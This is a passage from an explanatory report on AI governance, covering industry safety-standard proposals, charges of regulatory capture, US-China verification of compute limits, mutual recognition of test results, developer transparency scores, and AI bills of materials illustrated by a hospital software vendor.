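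OpenAI returned to the subject on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which offers a starting point for shared safety standards. Altman and Greg Brockman, who signed it, argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Any such limit would need a way of measuring capability that rivals accept.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry, or a few companies in it, shapes the rules for its own benefit. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found various proposals but no clear rules, and noted pushback from competitors, campaigners and governments.

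The charge is most convincing where companies would help write the tests, because they know how their own models perform before anyone sets the pass mark. If three large developers already run a certain kind of monitoring, they can recommend it as the minimum, comply at no extra cost and leave smaller rivals to build it from scratch. Industry recommendations can also affect diplomacy, and Curi expects them to strongly influence how the United States coordinates with China on AI risks.

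This objection is less convincing against a government power to block training, because that power would apply to Anthropic as much as to anyone, and an industry trying to escape control would be unlikely to ask for it. Amodei could still be wrong about the remedy, or could benefit from a rule that is also good for the public. OpenAI proposes consulting the makers of both open and closed models, academics and independent experts, and says the standards shouldn't favour particular companies. Consultation alone wouldn't prevent capture, because the companies have far more staff to send to meetings. A stricter safeguard would be to let developers comment on a test but have people without a stake in the result set the pass mark.

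Other critics think the voluntary proposals are too weak. SiliconANGLE called enforcement the open question in Altman's July plan, and the September version leaves enforcement to national governments.

### What the United States and China could check

China and India belong to neither the G7 nor the Network, even though Chinese companies make some of the strongest open-weight models. The Network has one African member, Kenya, and none from Latin America. China does take part in ISO/IEC's work on AI and has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

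The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk directly about AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an AI dialogue that came out of the presidents' summit in Beijing in May 2026. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the US initially issued no matching statement. In September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed a system for warning each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that mistrust and accusations of AI theft are obstacles.

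A warning system is a modest start because it needs no inspections. But without inspections, a government that receives no warning can't tell whether the other side had no incident or kept one secret.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), written by researchers from both countries and elsewhere, examines how the two countries could go further. It starts by turning broad goals into claims that someone can check, such as "no training run in this data centre used more than 10²⁶ operations between January and June" rather than "We develop AI responsibly".

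The paper discusses three complementary approaches. In oversight-based verification, for example, inspectors could examine a company's training records. In proof-based verification, a developer could use cryptography to show that a computation followed agreed rules without revealing the model. Infrastructure-based verification could rely on instruments in the data centre or on the chips themselves. The researchers write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing, and the involvement of officials and industry.

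*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford's Martin School, is more optimistic about the technology. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that governments could check compliance with many kinds of agreement without speculative advances. With serious effort, they might be able to check compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years. Some agreements would need only existing hardware, while others would require large investments.

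Parts of a verification method already exist. Lawfare describes a pilot by AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined that used confidential computing, the protected areas on chips discussed earlier, and argues that the approach could be used widely today. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* cites early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other computing. Both methods should be easier to use with a cooperative company than with a suspicious state, because a government that controls the building, the power supply and the chips has many more ways to cheat.

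Cold War precedents suggest how rivals could build confidence in such tools. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment helped advance arms-control talks. In an AI version, both countries could monitor a small data centre running a known, harmless workload and compare their instruments' readings.

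The Lowy Institute argues that countries without frontier developers would be more trusted as inspectors, since they have no companies to favour and less use for a rival's secrets. It proposes Australia, but concedes that China would be unlikely to see Australia as neutral because it is an American ally.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also shows the limits of getting around a veto. In 1996 the consensus rule let one state block the text, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. Thirty years later the treaty has a working network of monitoring stations but isn't in force, partly because the United States and China haven't ratified it.

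### One method or several

A single method would let a hospital compare two vendors' scores, let a vendor pay for one test instead of five, and make it harder for a developer to choose the test on which it scores best. This would especially help buyers who can't judge the methods themselves.

The main risk of agreeing on a single method is that everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose each of three institutes has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous behaviour in a model. If they use different methods and their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time, compared with 20% if they share one method and the error lies in that method. Developers also know a single method in advance and can train their models to do well on it.

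Using several methods also produces more false alarms. If three methods each falsely flag 5% of harmless models, and their errors are independent, at least one method will flag about 14% of those models, and someone then has to decide which result to believe. In practice the methods would share some flaws, so both the benefit of using several and the increase in false alarms would be smaller.

It is probably sensible for countries and standards bodies to agree on how testers record and report results while keeping several ways of looking for danger. Common model identifiers, incident definitions and rules for stating uncertainty would make results comparable. Institutes could still write separate test items, use different graders and keep some tests secret. The joint exercise in which three institutes ran a task with the wrong file name shows why this variety helps.

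The best group for agreeing on a method may also depend on the subject. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares groups by how quickly they can respond, how legitimate others will find their work and how much expertise they have. Like-minded countries that signed a declaration on AI in Seoul rate high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and the paper considers them best suited to matters such as safety thresholds. Adding China lowers the speed rating and raises the legitimacy rating, both to medium. That larger group would suit standards that build mutual trust, such as plans for responding to incidents.

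### What mutual recognition would require

Mutual recognition is an agreement between countries to accept each other's test results or certificates. Their laws don't have to be identical. If Germany recognised British tests of the letter model, the vendor could test it once in London and use the result in Berlin, even if German law set a stricter limit on wrong doses.

For that to work, the two countries would have to agree on several things:

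- **The question.** Both must want to know the same thing about the same model, identified by its hashes. A British test on English letters says little about letters in German.
- **The tester's competence.** Laboratories usually show this through accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, in which an outside body checks their methods, staff and equipment. An AI tester would also need to show that it gets the expected result on a known model.
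- **The evidence.** The German regulator needs enough access to logs to investigate a suspicious result, without the vendor's secrets leaking.
- **Changes.** The countries must agree when a result expires, and who tells whom if the vendor fine-tunes the model or someone finds a fault in the test.
- **Legal effect.** German law must allow the regulator to rely on a foreign result.

The legal requirement is a problem for frontier models because AISI's tests and those of the American centre are voluntary. A pass from either has no legal effect in its own country, so there is little for another country to recognise. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act allows testing and certification bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU to do the work of the EU's own approved bodies if they meet equivalent requirements.

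OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* proposes a looser arrangement, in which a network of national institutions would establish shared methods and "recognize trusted evidence". A German regulator could then use the British logs in its assessment and still reach its own decision. This seems a more realistic first step, because it wouldn't force a government to accept a conclusion it doubts.

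The Common Criteria arrangement for computer security shows how far states are usually willing to go in accepting foreign evaluations. About 30 countries recognize each other's certificates for IT products, but only if the evaluation followed jointly written requirements or used one of the two lowest of seven levels of scrutiny. A country may also refuse a certificate for national security reasons. An agreement on AI would probably have similar limits, so it might help the hospital's vendor long before it could help the maker of a frontier model.

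## What developers do now and what common methods would change

Even if governments agree on a method, buyers will gain little until developers use it. Large developers publish a lot about what their models can do but much less about how they made them.

### What the large developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has published the size of its training data. The average was about 41 points, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each got 14.

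The 17-point fall probably exaggerates how much more secretive companies became, because the researchers also changed the questions. They wrote 55 new ones, revised 36 and kept nine unchanged. Some of the revised questions are stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

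Some companies became less open, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published how much computation and energy it used for its 2024 model but not for its 2025 one. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

The table shows the share of points that nine of the companies earned on three subjects. The scores are for their main models as of May 2025, before the EU and California disclosure duties began.

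| Company | Weights | How it got its data | Computation | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | 25% | 0% | 60% |
| Google | Closed | 33% | 11% | 20% |
| OpenAI | Closed | 8% | 0% | 60% |
| xAI | Closed | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| IBM | Open | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 92% | 22% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | Open | 17% | 44% | 20% |
| Meta | Open | 33% | 22% | 20% |
| Alibaba | Open | 17% | 11% | 0% |

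Among the closed developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for what goes into a model, including data, computation and money. Anthropic and OpenAI did better on risks. They were two of only four companies that tested their models for risks before release and published the results at the same time.

Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of their models' abilities, but only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a buyer can't tell how much of a score comes from memorised answers.

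The five developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, but a company can release its weights without disclosing information about its data. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which are far more influential as open developers, averaged 30.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. It also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, which shows that full openness is possible.

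### What model-sharing sites reveal

Many of the models people download come from intermediaries who fine-tune, compress or repackage other people's models, rather than from large developers or companies that sell finished products. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing layer of these intermediaries on Hugging Face. The account "lmstudio-community", which mostly publishes compressed copies, received 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek.

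Longpre and colleagues also found that models with disclosed, available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. Some of this fall reflects a change in what people download. Small models for classifying and searching text used to dominate the site's downloads, but large generative models have since taken much of their share.

For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman ran the OWASP generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, from developers of every size. The resulting AIBOMs averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 69.

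| Information | Share of AIBOMs that had it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 10% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The last figure seems too low to reflect what developers write, because many model cards have a section on intended use. The generator probably missed these sections, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its limits may have affected which fields appeared.

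A vendor choosing a base model can check whether it cites a research paper and declares a dataset. In the study, 49% of models that did both documented technical limitations, compared with 7% of models that did neither. A high completeness score is a less useful guide because many of the 269 top-scoring models were compressed copies in the GGUF format. Liu and Tsai found that GGUF publishers don't disclose enough for anyone to confirm which weights a copy came from.

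### Who signs models and who publishes AIBOMs

Signing has spread faster than full documentation. NVIDIA signs every model in its catalogue, and IBM signs all versions of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's serving software automatically compares checksums of downloaded files, but checking the signature is a separate step for the customer.

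NVIDIA and Cohere both sign models but declined to take part in the transparency index. These choices are consistent, because a company can sign a model without disclosing any secrets about how it made the model.

IBM has gone further and released machine-readable information about the Granite 4.0 models and their datasets. IBM's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* calls this a first step and says a full AIBOM will take more work, although IBM already has most of the information. Since IBM has the highest transparency score and hasn't finished an AIBOM, a hospital shouldn't expect one from every vendor this year.

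### Why most developers don't disclose more

Developers have legal and commercial reasons not to disclose their data and computation. Copyright owners are suing several of them over training data, and many companies see their computing resources as a competitive advantage. These pressures don't fully explain the differences in disclosure, because IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model while Midjourney and the French developer Mistral earned none. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mostly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

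Customers seem to affect that choice. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more reason to ask questions. But the comparison is weak evidence because it relies on only four companies, all of which wrote their own reports for the index, and companies that did so tended to score higher.

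Developers that disclose little earn most of the revenue from running models for customers. IBM cites research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that found closed models account for about 96% of it. Nagle told IBM that customers of closed models have "no idea what's in the models" and pay more for them.

IBM uses a survey of 915 executives to make a business case for openness. The organisations that invested most in AI ethics reported 30% higher operating profit from AI than those that invested least. But profitable companies can also afford to spend more on ethics, and IBM markets its AI partly as trustworthy.

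### A route through suppliers and a route through buyers

If the market won't produce AIBOMs by itself, someone has to ask for them. Friedman and Leiserson's June 2026 memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes two ways of asking.

The supplier route starts with agreement on what an AIBOM must contain. A neutral non-profit would bring together developers, cloud companies, buyers, researchers and government agencies to choose a short list of facts that suppliers can readily obtain and that help in an emergency. The memo's model law requires an official to finish the list within 540 days and to consider 21 familiar fields, such as a model's version, licence and lineage. The government would then have 180 days to change its purchasing rules so that contracts require an AIBOM, bringing the total to about two years.

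A buyer or regulator can already require a seller to keep a machine-readable software bill of materials (SBOM) and an inventory of the software, models, datasets, tools and services in its product. The inventory must be good enough to show quickly whether a new fault affects the product. The seller wouldn't have to hand over the inventory, but would have to use it to answer questions. For example, a European company could ask whether any of the training data came from places without data protection laws.

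The payment card industry's security standard already takes roughly this approach. It requires companies to keep an inventory of their custom software and any outside components, but doesn't prescribe a format.

Friedman and Leiserson see risks in taking either route alone. Without customers waiting for the result, the suppliers' discussions could go on for a long time with little practical effect. If buyers demanded AIBOMs before anyone had agreed on the contents, vendors would have to prepare a different one for each customer. If buyers asked only for an internal inventory, they would have to trust the seller that it exists. Friedman and Leiserson therefore recommend pursuing both routes together, with a published timetable that ends in a requirement to provide AIBOMs.

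This plan is sensible for companies that sell to governments or hospitals, but the maker of Base-8B has little reason to comply, because it gives its model away and loses no sales by ignoring the request. Friedman and Leiserson accept that many of the largest commercial developers will keep their training data secret. They want suppliers to record such gaps as "known unknowns" and hope that this will gradually shift the norm, which might work for companies that could lose paying customers.

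### How a voluntary method becomes hard to refuse

Ordinary SBOMs show how long this can take. The US government began its formal work on them in 2018, and the EU's requirement starts in December 2027, more than nine years later. The idea spread widely in the meantime. Friedman and Leiserson cite a count by Cybeats, which sells SBOM software, of 88 related standards and regulations by June 2026. More than 24 products were signed up for a government showcase in 2024.

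Those numbers show that SBOMs have become more widely used, but there is still little evidence that they have made anyone safer. Many SBOMs are incomplete, and the best-known figure for time saved is an advocate's estimate. Demand can also weaken, as it did in January when the White House relaxed its rules for software suppliers.

SBOMs spread in large part through contracts, and AIBOMs probably would too. Once one large hospital group requires a record, the vendor has to build a process for making it and can then offer the same record to other customers. Card security also spread through contracts, since shops must follow the standard if they want to accept cards. An AIBOM also gives the buyer a simple way to check whether the vendor complied with the contract. If the product contains a model that the record omits, the omission alone can be a breach, and the buyer doesn't have to prove that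 the model is dangerous.

Customer questionnaires add milder pressure. Hospitals tend to copy questions from official guidance, so a vendor that keeps no inventory may have to admit this to many customers, which gives it a good reason to start one. Insurers can ask the same question, and could refuse to pay after an attack if the vendor falsely claimed to keep an inventory.

Courts can turn a precaution into a legal benchmark, sometimes before most companies have adopted it. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug companies didn't supply radios at the time, but the sets were cheap and reliable. A hospital suing its vendor could make a similar argument about AIBOMs once the tools for generating them are good enough, but it would be harder to make today because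 those tools leave so many fields blank.

### What would change for the hospital's vendor

Suppose the vendor has 30 hospital customers, and each sends its own form with 100 questions, 40 of which cover facts that belong in a standard record. If all the hospitals accepted the record in place of those 40 answers, the vendor would write 1,200 fewer answers, but it would still have to write the other 1,800, on subjects such as staff training and support. A vendor with two customers would avoid only 80 answers, which may be less work than making the record.

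The table shows how common methods would affect the rest of the vendor's work.

| Subject | Work added | Duplicate work removed | What depends on Base-8B's maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Updating the record with every release | A different component list for each customer | Sources of the base model's training data |
| Files | Hashing and signing all seven files | Separate delivery checks for each customer | The maker's own hashes and signature |
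| Faults | Watching for warnings about datasets as well as code | Thirty sets of emails after each alert | News of faults in the base model's data |
| Tests | Keeping full logs and reporting uncertainty | Repeating the same general test for each buyer | Whether the model saw the test items in training |
| Promises about data | Opening the training folders to an auditor | Separate audits of the same promise | Any audit of the maker's own data |

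The shared test wouldn't replace a local one on each hospital's own notes.

The vendor could not fill in the last column, however much extra work it did. It probably could not afford to train a replacement for Base-8B. IBM told the index's researchers that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final training run.

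The vendor could instead build on a better-documented model, such as IBM's. It would have to fine-tune that model on the letters, repeat the tests and accept any difference in quality. Even then the hospital wouldn't know everything about the training data, since the index covers only the five largest sources of each kind.

### Who would bear the costs

Critics argue that common methods favour large firms, which can hire people to fill in forms and spread the cost over many products. In the vendor's example, the saving grows with the number of customers, which supports this argument. One company told the index's researchers that its team was too busy to prepare a report.

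But size doesn't seem to be what stops most companies from disclosing more. AI21 Labs and Writer, a start-up that sells AI to businesses, scored 66 and 72, well ahead of Google, Amazon and Meta. Buyers could also lighten the burden by asking small vendors only for hashes, versions, lineage and a list of known gaps. That would cover most emergencies, and free tools can produce much of it.

Volunteers who publish open-weight models would find these requirements harder to meet because they have no customers to share the cost. A strict purchasing rule could also lead companies to drop volunteers' models, even good ones. The fairest solution is probably to put the duty on whoever sells the finished product, as the buyer route does. Open-weight models are easier to test, since anyone can download the files, hash them and run the agreed tests without the maker's help.

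For closed developers, the most useful change would be better information about versions. Their customers can't hash the weights, so they need the developer to tell them exactly which model they are using and when it will change. Wan and colleagues found that Amazon and xAI were among the companies that didn't disclose how they number and retire versions. Publishing these policies would reveal little to competitors. Common methods would probably do less to open up these companies' training data, because a developer could write "withheld" in its documentation and keep selling the model.

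### Paperwork and outdated tests

Another criticism is that companies will produce the documents and change nothing else. In a study by Erfan and colleagues, for example, almost every AIBOM had something in the description field, which would satisfy a rule requiring a description. But only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were meaningful, and the rest were placeholders.

Friedman and Leiserson concede that AIBOMs "do not, in and of themselves, significantly improve customer supply chain security". They expect the benefit to come when someone uses the record to respond to a new threat. Buyers can reduce the paperwork problem by requiring facts they can check. The hospital can compare a hash with its files in minutes, but it can't check a paragraph about the vendor's commitment to responsible AI.

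A common method could also keep a test in use long after it has stopped being informative. Suppose the hospital's contract requires a score of 85% on the public set of 1,000 case notes. In three years, every vendor may have trained its model on those notes and reached 99%, and under the contract that score would still count as proof of quality.

The researchers kept the transparency index relevant to current models by rewriting most of its questions, but nobody can now say how much of the 17-point fall was a real drop in transparency. Testers could avoid this problem by running the old and new versions side by side for a year. The contract could then specify how the vendor reports its results and name an independent body to choose the test, so that the hospital wouldn't have to renegotiate whenever a benchmark is no longer useful.

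Common methods should probably cut repeated work for a vendor with many customers, provided the customers give up their own forms. If each hospital asks for the standard record as well as its old questionnaire, the vendor will have more to fill in. Facts such as versions, hashes and licences are easiest to compare. Safety scores will be harder to compare, as the joint exercises showed. A hospital group could start by replacing the component questions on its form with the standard record, and keep its own test of the letters until it has seen how well the shared test predicts the results.
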